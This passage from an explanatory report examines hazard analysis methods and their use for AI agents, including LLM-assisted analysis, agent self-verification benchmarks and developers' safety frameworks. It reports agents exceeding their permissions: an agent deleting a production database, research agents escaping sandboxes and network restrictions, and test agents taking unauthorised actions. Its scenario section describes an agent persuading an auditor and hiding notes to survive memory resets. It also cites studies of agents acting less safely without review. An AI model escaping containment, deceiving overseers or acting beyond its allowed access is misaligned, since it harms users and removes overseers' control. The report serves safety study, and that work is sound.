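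If that account is right, the analysis identified a specific danger years before it appeared in service. But this is one case, chosen from a large literature by people who favour the method, so it is weak evidence of how often STPA succeeds. The finding also did not prevent the shutdowns, which happened on systems other than the one analysed. New software and procedures came only after the second shutdown, and they matched what the analysts had recommended years earlier.

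The experts suggested that such findings aren't shared because a company that tries a new method and discovers a weakness has little incentive to tell its regulator. Disclosure could delay certification and invite questions that its competitors don't face. This also distorts the evidence, since companies may keep their most important discoveries private and people who publish on STPA have reason to report their successes.

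### Why accident rates are hard to interpret

The direct test would compare accidents with and without the analysis. Potts and colleagues explain that even if safety improved after a workshop and the changes that followed, it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the analysis.

The decline in failures at Google shows almost nothing about the effect of STPA. According to the USENIX article, failures have become rarer over 25 years, even as the company's services have grown enormously. But Holthaus says that STPA training began there only in 2021, and the engineers credit the longer trend to many other practices, such as releasing changes gradually and studying every outage.

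Most before-and-after comparisons have a similar problem. Companies often adopt new safety methods after an unusually bad year, and the following year would probably have been better anyway. They also tend to hire safety staff and replace old equipment at the same time. Comparisons between companies are biased too, because a company that volunteers for hazard analysis is likely to be more careful in other ways. An analysis can also make people report problems they used to ignore, so recorded incidents may rise even as actual incidents fall.

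Major incidents are also so rare that the effect of hazard analysis is hard to measure. Suppose a company averages four a year, and hazard analysis reduces that to three. Annual counts vary so much that the company would need about 27 years of records before the change, and another 27 after it, to have an even chance of a statistically clear result. By then it would be running different systems with different staff. If the analysis halved the rate to two a year, about six years on each side would be enough. A single company could therefore detect a large effect, but it would usually miss a modest one that was still worthwhile.

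So the lack of a visible fall in accidents is only weak evidence that hazard analysis fails, and no evidence that it works. Organisations that require hazard analysis rely mostly on the claim that analysts find real hazards, and on the reasonable belief that people will fix the hazards they know about.

### What defenders of the methods reply

Some defenders say poor results come from poor execution. Thomas and Van Houdt write that an STPA team needs an expert facilitator, typically with years of experience on large projects, and that success is limited without one. None of the participants in the London clinic had used such methods before, and nine of the ten wanted more time. Thomas and Van Houdt also report that practitioners with standard training consistently found the known flaws in the Rolls-Royce system when they analysed it.

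This objection has some merit, since it would be unfair to judge surgery by the results of first-year students. But Potts and colleagues answer that health services are encouraging just such beginners to use the methods, under the same time limits. The objection is also untestable if people raise it only after a failure, because anyone can say that a team that missed a hazard didn't follow the method properly. Testing it requires deciding who counts as qualified before seeing the results.

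Potts and colleagues expect some variation between lists because the exercise is essentially qualitative, and they recommend combining several methods with data from past incidents. Their own figures support this, since their two workshops identified 61 and 72 risks separately and about 110 together. A company with eight hours available might do better with two separate groups than with one long meeting, though nobody has tested that choice.

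The team's discussion may also be worth more than the list of hazards it produces. Potts and colleagues suggest that making a team aware of risk could matter as much for safety as identifying particular hazards. Four of the five people in the HFMEA workshop said it had changed their understanding of the risks in their work, compared with one of five in the SWIFT workshop. If the methods help by raising awareness, comparing their lists of hazards underestimates their value, and a team would lose much of the benefit if an outside consultant did the analysis and delivered a finished document.

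The most persuasive defence of hazard analysis is that it costs little compared with a major incident. Suppose the two Google engineers worked half-time, so that the pilot took five months of one engineer's time. At $20,000 a month, that is $100,000. If a major incident costs $1 million, a one-in-ten chance of preventing one would cover the cost of the pilot. The analysis would therefore break even even if the claim about four incidents overstated the benefit fortyfold.

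However, this calculation includes only the cost of the analysis. If the analysis produced 100 scenarios, and each cost $20,000 to investigate and fix, the total would be $2.1 million, and the company would need to prevent more than two incidents to break even. It would then lose money if the claim were more than about twice too high. The case for doing a cheap analysis is therefore strong even on weak evidence, but the case for acting on every scenario is weaker and depends on whether the team can tell which ones matter. The evidence from the clinic suggests that two teams would often disagree about which ones do.

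### What carries over to AI agents

None of these studies measured accidents caused by AI agents, so their numbers shouldn't be applied to them. A score of 0.55 from Finnish process plants in the 1980s is not an estimate of how many of an agent's failures a team would foresee. The best score in that study was for physical equipment, which matters least for an agent that works through software.

The pattern behind the numbers is more likely than the numbers themselves to apply to AI agents, because it concerns the people doing the analysis. A team analysing a coding agent will rely on its own experience and stop when it gets tired, as the pharmacists presumably did. Suokas and Pyy's evaluators thought the methods were weakest on information, management and misjudged states, and many agent failures are of these kinds. For example, the agent at PocketOS used a token whose power its owners had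 misunderstood, and it may have misjudged which system it was changing.

The clinic's problem with boundaries looks especially relevant. Its worst risks arose where patients passed from one organisation to another, which the diagram didn't cover. At PocketOS, the relevant facts were split between two companies, and an analysis of only the agent and its instructions would have missed Railway's instant deletion. It would be safer to include everything the agent's credentials can reach, though the diagram would be much larger.

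Google's outage involved a program that acted on bad information with nobody watching, which is close to what people fear from agents. Anyone could have stopped the change for several weeks, but the delay didn't prevent the outage because nobody knew that they should. An undo period after an agent deletes something likewise doesn't help if nobody knows to use it.

Other features of the older studies don't carry over well to AI agents. Participants in the London workshops went through a fixed series of tasks and asked what could go wrong at each. An agent often chooses its own steps, so no such series exists in advance. Potts and colleagues mention analysing the functions a system has to fulfil instead of the order of its tasks, which suits agents better. For the customer table, one function might be "keep every change a customer has confirmed", which applies whatever steps the agent takes.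 An agent's behaviour can also change with a new model version, whereas the clinic's procedures would still have been recognisable a year later.

Mylius has tried STPA on an AI agent, though only on paper. He took a published scenario in which an AI company uses an agent for its own research and fears that the agent will send secret code outside. Working through the commands that people and programs give each other, he found several ways for the safeguards to fail:

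- staff detect an attempt to send code out, but delay shutting the agent down because an important project is unfinished;
- the agent persuades the human auditor that a suspicious piece of work is harmless;
- the agent stores notes in ordinary files, which survive when the system resets its memory.

These are plausible, and a purely technical review could easily miss the first two. But the earlier safety case sketch for that scenario was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding more than it contained is weak evidence for the method. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have reached similar results. He suggests that an AI company assign one or two people to a trial, record the cost, and compare what they find with the risks the company has already identified. That would test the first claim in a real setting, and adding a second pair working separately would also test whether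 different analysts reach the same findings.

Operators of AI agents can test whether hazard analysis prevents accidents by running the same agent thousands of times on copies of a system, with and without the safeguards that an analysis recommended. If 1 per cent of table repairs did harm without the safeguards and 0.5 per cent did with them, about 4,700 independent repairs in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. These runs might take a few days, whereas the owner of a chemical plant could never arrange thousands of comparable trials.

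The result would show only whether one team's safeguards work on one system, because all 4,700 repairs would share whatever that team had overlooked. To test whether hazard analysis works in general, researchers would have to recruit many teams with similar agents, randomly choose which teams do the analysis, and have people who haven't seen the lists decide what counts as harm. The aviation exercise already used part of this design by keeping the real failures secret until the experts had finished.

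## Can a language model do the analysis?

The two workshops in the London clinic took eight hours in total, and each missed more than half of what the other found. A language model can write a list of hazards in minutes. It could help human analysts before an agent is deployed, or the agent could use it to examine its own next action just before acting. People have time to correct a mistake made before deployment, but a mistake made just before an action may take effect at once.

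### Early tests with human analysts

The first experiments used ChatGPT as a conversation partner. In 2023, Diemert and Weber asked it about possible causes of hazards in three versions of a simple system, each more complex than the last. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, reports that 64 per cent of ChatGPT's responses contained useful information. That was encouraging for a product not designed for this task, though a response can contain some useful information and still be mostly unhelpful.

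*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT by having it apply STPA to a car's automatic emergency brake and to a system that manages demand for electricity. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT may be inadequate without human intervention because it is unreliable, but they were more hopeful about careful use. A year later, Charalampidou and colleagues had the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT write unsafe control actions. Siddique reports that experts had to correct about half of them.

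Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini work on their own on STPA and on FRAM, a method for studying how a system's functions affect each other. ChatGPT gave fuller answers and kept to the requested format better, but neither model reasoned about the system as a whole or followed up on its own earlier output. The second failure is serious in STPA because each stage builds on the one before. For example, a model might name a privacy leak as a hazard and then list unsafe commands without connecting them to it. Sujan, Slater and Crumpton, in *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, saw more promise in the same two products when an analyst prompted them interactively.

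The lowest scores come from HAZOP. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) calls for better prompts, training on the specific field and improved reasoning to make such work more reliable. According to Siddique, the study covered four leading models, and only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. At that rate, a model that wrote 50 scenarios would produce roughly 10 to 18 valid ones, and an engineer would have to read all 50 to find them. (Siddique credits this study to the wrong researchers, so it would be wise to check the originals before relying on the figures he quotes.)

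### Whether newer models do better

Most of these tests used models from 2023 and 2024. They also used different systems and different standards of success, so ordering their scores by date wouldn't show a trend.

*From Checklists to Chatbots* (Hildebrandt and Arigi, 2025) tested a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.1, on human reliability assessment, which estimates how operators might fail in an emergency. The emergency was a ruptured steam generator tube, and two experts in the method reviewed the results. The model showed substantial knowledge of the field, but it had also written the scenarios it analysed, so the test provides little evidence of how it would perform on an unfamiliar plant. Siddique also cites a 2026 benchmark in which performance varied significantly between categories of hazard. An average score could therefore hide poor performance in the category that matters most to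 a particular operator.

Narrower tasks give better results. *Improving System Safety in Aviation* (2025) describes a small Llama model fine-tuned to extract losses, hazards and constraints from documents explaining how an aircraft system will operate. Three other programs check the output. One picks out the relevant sentences (95 per cent accurate), one detects incorrect sentences (89 per cent) and one identifies what is wrong with them (83 per cent). If those rates held for flawed sentences and the errors were independent, all three programs would handle about 70 per cent of the flawed sentences correctly. The system could save an engineer a lot of reading, but it will not find hazards that the documents' writers overlooked.

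### The competence shadow

Even a fairly good list can make the final analysis worse if the person who reads it stops looking for herself. Siddique calls this the *competence shadow* and suggests four ways in which it could happen:

- The list sets the frame. An engineer who reads about corrupt backups and lost connections will think of more faults like those, and may never ask what is writing wrong entries to the customer table.
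- Checking uses up attention. It is easier to verify the entries on a page than to search for missing ones, because the work has an end and progress is visible.
- The reviewer doubts herself. If she thinks of a hazard that the model left out, she may assume that the model had a reason.
- Managers cut the schedule. Once they have seen a draft appear in minutes, they allow less time for the whole analysis, which makes the other three effects stronger.

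Siddique turns this into arithmetic. Suppose a person working alone finds 85 per cent of the hazards and a model finds 65 per cent. If reading the model's list did her no harm, she would find 85 per cent of the remaining 35, and the two together would reach about 95 per cent. Siddique reduces her ability to find the remaining hazards by a factor for each effect, in the order above:

0.65 + 0.35 × (0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.68

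So the pair finds 68 per cent, well below what she would have found without any help.

The theory is plausible, but Siddique chose the four factors as illustrations and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The factor for attention, 0.3, has the largest effect. It implies that someone who spends 30 per cent of her time searching finds only 30 per cent of what she would find in a full search. That seems too pessimistic, because people usually find the easiest hazards first.

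The formula does show what a trial would need to measure. With these starting figures, reading the model's list first is better than working alone if the reviewer keeps more than about 67 per cent of her own ability to find what the model missed. Siddique's factors leave her with 10 per cent. The alternative is a better model. With his factors, it would have to find about 84 per cent of the hazards by itself before the pair matched the person alone. (His paper says 74 per cent, which doesn't agree with its own formula.)

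Siddique then compares four ways of dividing the work:

| Arrangement | Who does what | Share of hazards found in his example |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | The model writes the analysis, and a person reviews it | 68% |
| Separate lists | People and the model work without seeing each other's results, and a lead analyst merges them | 88% |
| Model as clerk | People find the hazards, and the model handles formatting, templates and cross-references to standards | 84% |
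| Person first | A person finishes her own list, and the model then looks for gaps | 90% |

The ranking is less reliable than it looks in the table. The figure for separate lists is based on three human analysts, but the figures for "model first" and "person first" are based on one. With one analyst, the formula for separate lists gives 84 per cent, slightly less than she finds alone. That can't be right, because merging a second list with hers removes nothing from it. The 90 per cent for "person first" also depends on managers giving her enough time to make her own list properly.

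Some outside evidence suggests that the arrangement matters. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities, although the same tool helped with others. The consultants were not looking for hazards, so the experiment supports the general idea but none of the particular numbers. Still, the advice to write one's own list before opening the model's is easy to follow. People lose the time they would have saved by starting from a draft, but they keep the two lists different, which is the only reason to have a second one.

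### A tool that fills every cell

Software around the model can reduce some of the weaknesses that Kaya and colleagues found. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a free program in which language models help build an STPA, and engineers can trace how its parts connect. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) goes further and removes the model's control over the structure of the analysis.

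In their tool, the model proposes the losses, the hazards and a map of who commands what. An ordinary program then creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason that type doesn't apply. The calendar agent's three tools would produce twelve slots, one for each cell of the earlier grid. Without the slots, a model might omit the case where `send_email` comes too late, but here the program always creates a slot for it. Each unsafe control action then gets a slot for a constraint that would prevent it.

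Eight automatic checks look for faults such as vague wording, overconfident claims and references to unverified safety standards. An engineer can always read the draft, but if the checks find errors, the tool won't produce a PDF or email the report unless she records a reason for overriding the checks.

The tool also logs every call to the model, with the time, the model's name, the settings and a *hash* of the question and the answer. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text. The log makes it much easier to tell which model produced which hazard. By default, it stores the hashes but not the text itself, so users can check that a saved copy is genuine but can't recover a text that nobody saved.

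Tetteh and colleagues ran the tool on an emergency brake, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183, although the program made both go through every slot. Much of the difference probably comes from the maps the models drew, because a map with more controllers and commands has more slots to fill. The completeness of any STPA grid depends on its map. In another case, eight of DeepSeek's answers broke off partway, and the tool recorded those slots as "not applicable" with a note in the log, so the grid still looked full.

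The most convincing result is that instructions specific to hazard analysis improved the tool's answers. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to elicit bad practice, such as inventing a standard or skipping a type of unsafe control action, and graded each answer 0, 1 or 2. The average was 1.03 with no special instructions and 1.05 with a general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest. With 21 principles specific to hazard analysis, it rose to 1.85. The share of requests handled fully safely rose from 10 to 80 per cent.

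They also had the tool analyse itself, to see whether it would arrive at those 21 principles and at eight more about governance, such as logging every call. Here stronger models did better:

| Pair of models | Principles for the analysis (of 21) | Governance principles (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 8 |

This is some evidence of progress, but both pairs had all 29 principles in their instructions, and the scoring program checked only for matching words and phrases.

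Tetteh and colleagues failed to replicate the result of an exploratory run, which had suggested that the tool covered all eight governance principles only with its most complete instructions. When they repeated the test with fixed settings, the weaker pair matched six principles with no special instructions and three with the full set. Further repeats suggested that most of the variation was noise. A longer description of the same tool also raised the score from three to eight. These results, which they report openly, are a good reason to distrust any single run of a model, including one that looks impressive.

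No practising safety engineers have independently scored the tool's output, so the experiments measure how much the tool writes and in what form, but not how many of the 183 unsafe control actions an expert would accept or what they would add.

### Simulating an action before taking it

The second job, in which a machine examines its own next action, is older than language models. In 2014, Alan Winfield and colleagues in Bristol gave a small robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings. Before each move, the robot simulated its possible actions, estimated how each would affect itself and others nearby, and then chose one. In one experiment, it moved to stop a second robot, standing in for a person, from falling into a hole. This works in a small arena because the physics is simple and the robot can see everything that matters, but an agent with access to email and databases would need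 a simulator of the company it works for.

ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to simulate an agent's tools. When the agent sends a command to delete a file, the model writes a plausible reply, and no real file is affected. ToolEmu includes 144 test cases and 311 tools. It lets developers observe dangerous behaviour with little effort before they release an agent, but the simulated world contains only what the model generates.

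### Recognising a risk and taking it anyway

In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) used ToolEmu to test whether agents apply what they know about risk. They ran several agents on the test cases, collected the runs in which an agent did something risky, and removed duplicates and unsuitable cases, leaving 328. They made three tests from each run. Suppose a user with a nearly full disk asks for more space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they are important. In the first test, the model reads a general description of this behavior and judges whether it is risky. In the second, it reads the detailed record of the run and makes the same judgment. In the third, it takes the agent's place just before the risky step and continues from there.

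The first three columns of figures below show the share of cases in which four of the models passed each test. The last two show results on the third test with a remedy in place.

| Model | Sees the risk in general | Sees it in the record | Acts safely | Acts safely with safety instructions | Acts safely with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
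| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

The nine models that Tang and colleagues tested averaged 78 per cent on the second test and 13 per cent on the third. The gap between a model's two scores had almost no correlation with its general capability. The researchers suspect that developers mostly train models to be safe in conversation and that this training carries over poorly to action, but they don't claim to have established the cause.

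The gap is real, but two features of the tests make it look larger than it would in ordinary use. Every case was risky, so a model that called everything dangerous would have scored 100 per cent on the first two tests. The cases also came from runs that had already gone wrong, so the 13 per cent on the third test measures how often agents act safely in situations where they are known to fail, not in everyday tasks.

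The remedy is to have the same model also act as a verifier. It checks each action the agent proposes, and if it finds a risk, it explains the problem and the agent tries again. Before this check, a further step rewrites the situation in general terms, because the models were better at spotting risks in that form. In one example, the verifier without this step flagged the dates in a financial report, while the verifier with it flagged that the agent was about to send sensitive information without the user's consent.

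Across the eight models that used the verifier, the average share of safe runs rose from 14 to 69 per cent. Tang and colleagues report this as a 55 per cent reduction, but the change is 55 percentage points. Adding safety instructions to the agent's prompt had already raised the average to 45 per cent, which accounts for more than half of the gain. The verifier barely affected how helpful the agents were, and a single round of criticism brought most of the benefit. About three runs in ten were still unsafe, as graded by another language model.

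### When no safe way to obey exists

The models in that study are now old. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. (*AURA-Eval* is unrelated to the AURA scoring framework.) They took 157 records of agents at work, cut each one off at a point where the next decision mattered, and had each model write the next thought and action. They made 1,249 cases by changing one feature at a time.

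They separate cases where the agent can do what the user asked without causing the harm from cases where it can't. When it can't, it has to warn, ask, refuse or suggest something else. Without this distinction, an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

| Group of models | Unsafe actions when a safe way exists | Unsafe actions when none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 5–7% | 27–40% |
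| Other general open-weight models | 12–22% | 58–83% |

All 20 models did worse when there was no safe way to carry out the request. The frontier models at least proposed an alternative in more than a quarter of those cases, while the open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run) more often just carried out the request. This suggests that good models find a safe route fairly reliably if there is one, but are much less reliable at telling the user that the job shouldn't go ahead as described. Option A in the database example would be such a case if the user insisted on deleting the table and the only backup was corrupt.

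Shang and colleagues also tested the effect of oversight. They took 86 cases in which the agent had acted safely and rewrote them so that nobody could review the action before it took effect. The agent acted unsafely in 45 of the rewritten cases. For example, models that had at first held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company sent it once the user had approved the sharing in advance and become unavailable, even though the data was just as sensitive. Operators who hope that an agent will be more careful when it works alone should therefore test that directly.

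Models that explained the risk in their reasoning tended to act more safely, but when the smallest Llama model described the likely harm in full, about half of its actions were still unsafe. Recognizing a risk and acting safely thus remain separate problems in newer tests. The frontier models' results look much better than those Tang and colleagues reported, but the cases differ too much to say how much of that is progress.

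Three language models graded the actions by majority vote. On a sample of 84 actions, a panel of five models agreed with human annotators about safety 79 per cent of the time. That level of agreement is good enough to trust a difference between 6 and 30 per cent, but not one between 5 and 7.

### Guardrails that accumulate

A verifier starts from nothing each time. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called EVOLVE that saves what it learns as small programs. When EVOLVE encounters a new kind of risk, a language model writes a program to detect it. EVOLVE merges this program with a similar one from its library and runs the result in an isolated environment. An auditor, also a language model, checks the program for ten types of security flaw before it can enter the library. In one case, an agent was about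 to transfer money to an unknown address it had found in a notepad. EVOLVE wrote a program to check for this, which can be reused when another agent tries to pay an unverified account.

Yang and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.92 on three sets of test cases, higher than those of four rival systems. The F1 score combines the share of dangerous cases a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Accumulating programs seems to have added little. On one test set, removing the part that retrieves and merges old programs lowered the score from 0.91 to 0.89, while replacing the open-ended analysis of new risks with a fixed list lowered it to 0.64.

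A system with scores like these would also have a much higher share of false alarms in deployment, where dangerous cases are rarer than in a benchmark. Roughly half of the benchmark cases are dangerous. A system that catches 90 per cent of those, and is right in 90 per cent of its alarms, wrongly flags about one safe case in ten. Suppose it missed dangerous commands and flagged safe ones at the same rates for the earlier agent, which issues 400 commands a day and makes one dangerous mistake in 10,000. The system would raise about 40 false alarms a day, and it would have a one-in-ten chance of missing the dangerous command that the agent issues about once every 25 days.

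The audit was needed because, on average, more than 20 per cent of the new guardrail programs contained security flaws before it. For programming tasks with the DeepSeek model, the share fell from 45 per cent to 8 per cent after the audit. But a language model also counted the flaws, so part of the improvement may show only that the two models classify the same things as flaws. Programs that pass the audit stay in the library and influence later ones, so a flaw that both models miss could spread.

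### Shared blind spots

The main arguments for letting agents check themselves are speed and coverage. No person can examine 400 commands a day with much care, but boredom doesn't affect a verifier's checks. A verifier can also consider each command in context, which a rule written months earlier can't.

A language model can catch some of its own mistakes, so the usual objection, that whatever misled it the first time will mislead it again, is too strong. In tests by Tang and colleagues, the same model rejected many actions that it would otherwise have taken. An agent in the middle of a job may fail to use something it knows, and asking it directly about risk can prompt it to use that knowledge.

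But a second look doesn't help much if the model never had the information. At PocketOS, the agent later wrote that it had guessed the volume belonged to the test system. A verifier reading the same record might have asked whether anyone had confirmed the guess, but it couldn't have known that the guess was false.

A verifier catches fewer dangerous actions when it shares the agent's false beliefs. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 proposed actions are dangerous and the verifier misses one dangerous action in ten. If its misses are independent of the agent's reasons, only 1 in 1,000 gets through. Now suppose half of the dangerous actions rest on a false belief that the verifier shares. It misses all 5 of those and a tenth of the other 5, so 5.5 get through on average. The check still stops nearly half of the dangerous actions, but anyone who had tested it only on mistakes it didn't share with the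 agent would expect it to stop 90 per cent.

Using a different company's model is an obvious way to make the analysis more independent, but the evidence on how much this helps is mixed. When Tetteh and colleagues combined the self-analyses of four models from three companies, the combined analyses covered no more principles than the most thorough model's analysis alone. Shang and colleagues found no sign that models are more lenient towards models from the same company. Replacing a judge from the same company as the model under test changed the share of actions rated safe by at most two percentage points. However, those judges were given a written explanation of the risk, whereas an agent checking its own next action has to find the risk first.

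A check stops more dangerous actions when it has its own source of information. In the example above, a program that looked up the facts behind each action and exposed four out of five of the false beliefs would reduce the number of dangerous actions that get through from 5.5 to 1.5 in 1,000. A second model that read only the agent's record and accepted the same false beliefs would still let about 5 through. For the customer table, the program could run the test restore before letting the agent delete anything, so neither the agent nor its verifier would have to judge whether the backup is sound.

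## What do AI developers and regulators do now?

The largest AI companies publish frameworks for assessing the dangers of their models, and governments have begun to ask for risk scenarios, logs and incident reports. The companies concentrate on disasters that a model might make possible, such as a biological attack. Their frameworks aren't designed for smaller failures, such as an agent deleting one business's customer table, so whoever deploys the agent has to do most of the analysis of those risks.

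### The companies' frameworks

An AI company's frontier safety policy sets out in advance which capabilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards the company must then have in place. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023 and later counted twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

In 2025, Mylius looked at how Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI said they found hazards. The companies mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but none described a systematic method. Workshops can find many hazards, as the ones in the London clinic did. But if a company doesn't say how its experts searched, outsiders can't tell which hazards the experts dismissed and which they never considered.

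OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has since published a fuller account. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, compares with the five steps as follows:

| Step | What OpenAI describes | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| List the scenarios | "Structured processes" that produce risk scenarios and threat models | Which processes, and when a list is long enough |
| Judge them | Estimates of severity and probability for cyberattacks, for loss of control, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | How to assess harmful manipulation, where the work is at an early stage |
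| Compare the actions | A decision on whether the residual risk is acceptable | Whether another design would serve the same purpose more safely |
| Choose mitigations | Safeguards suited to the model, and a written justification for accepting the risk | Which safeguard addresses which scenario, and who owns it |
| Record the outcome | Investigations of incidents and their root causes | How the results compare with the earlier estimates |

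Mylius's finding therefore still holds for OpenAI, but in a weaker form. The company now says its search for hazards is structured, but doesn't name the method. Parts of the framework resemble good practice elsewhere. For example, the written justification must include foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it, much like the "reopen the decision if" row in a hazard log. OpenAI also treats a single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools or prompts might reveal more.

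The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works backward from severe harms in a few fields and sets each threshold at the minimum capability a model would need to contribute to the harm. It calls for a safety-case review before the company releases a model that has reached a threshold, and it extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that reach the thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage is closer to a published scenario analysis, though the model it covers, Claude Opus 4, had already been in use for months. The report considered several ways in which the model might undermine people's work and judged the overall risk very low but not negligible. Both documents lead to a verdict on one model rather than a choice between alternatives, and neither includes a log of who maintains each safeguard.

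A wider review, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), supports Mylius. It finds that developers' new safety practices often fit badly with established risk management and may even undermine it. It describes the use of hazard analysis and system safety engineering for the most capable models as comparatively limited. It also sorts the open problems into three types: experts don't agree on what to do, AI practice conflicts with established methods, or people agree on what to do but don't do it well. More research would help with the first type but not much with the third. The review leaves out monitoring and record-keeping to keep its scope manageable, so it covers little of the fifth step.

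The frameworks also focus on very large harms. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI prepares for capabilities whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. These criteria help it concentrate on a few dangers, but they can leave out a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI listed long-range autonomy and "undermining safeguards" among the areas that did not yet meet its criteria.

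Timing is another limitation, because an agent can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as three organisations found in 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" threshold, but it sets requirements during development only at the "Critical" threshold. The newer framework likewise applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal use only in some cases.

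### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes an unreleased model that accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. OpenAI had relied on a *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running programs, and wrongly assumed it would contain the agents.

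A scenario list would very plausibly have included this failure, since most engineers would first ask what happens if the sandbox doesn't hold. Mylius's analysis of an imaginary research agent, published ten months earlier, had also listed a general form of the hazard, unauthorised connections to outside services. Thinking of the scenario was probably easier than believing it was likely enough to justify delaying a test. The choice of Hugging Face as a target would have been much harder to foresee, but the safeguards didn't depend on foreseeing it.

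OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets a score for its results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the lasting changes. The company now believes it should train its most capable models without live internet access, and it monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the research environment, to find weaknesses first.

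The first round of repairs was not enough. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that on 20 September, a research model in training got past the network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. This time the false assumption was that the new restrictions covered every route out. A second pass through the analysis should have included a scenario in which one of the new barriers has a gap, because any barrier can have one.

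The same report describes an OpenAI control system that can stop research models within 35 seconds of a command, so that they produce no further output. It is part of the shared infrastructure, so research teams don't each have to build their own. It is a useful last safeguard against an agent that works for hours, but it would be too slow to stop something like the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

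Anthropic's tests went wrong for a more basic reason, which Parnes (2026) describes in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The test machines were online, although the models' instructions said they were offline. This mistake removed a physical barrier and also made the instructions misleading, because a model that believes it is offline has some reason to treat every system it can reach as part of the exercise. Listing the test's assumptions and reversing them one at a time would have produced this scenario in minutes. An engineer could then have checked the connection by trying to open an outside web page from a test machine.

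Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic made this decision independently of any security incidents, so the delay is not evidence of how the company repaired its tests.

The UK AI Security Institute chose to give its agents internet access and assumed they would stay within the exercise. In 10 of 122 runs they did not, and investigators counted 19 unauthorised actions, according to Eurasia Review. Any list of scenarios for a cybersecurity test with an open connection should include the agent acting on a real project instead of the practice target. By 1 October, the institute had described further layers of network isolation, live monitoring and safer test designs, and acknowledged that nobody should assume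 any single layer is sufficient.

### Safety cases for training runs

Eight days after the September escape, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". A safety case, like the Nimrod's, is usually an argument for putting a system into use (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), but OpenAI's proposed check would come earlier, during training.

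The fullest account of the process is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. It would work roughly like this:

1. The training team argues that the run is safe, covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
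3. Senior leaders review the case, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. Staff also have a plan for pausing every affected run if they discover a problem that could invalidate the case.
5. After a serious incident, the company investigates the cause, notifies affected outsiders as soon as possible and publishes its findings at the end.

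These steps address several faults that the Nimrod inquiry found, such as advisers signing off documents they had not read. Requiring a dissent report helps with that fault because the report is hard to write without reading the safety case. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the leaders responsible for a training run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

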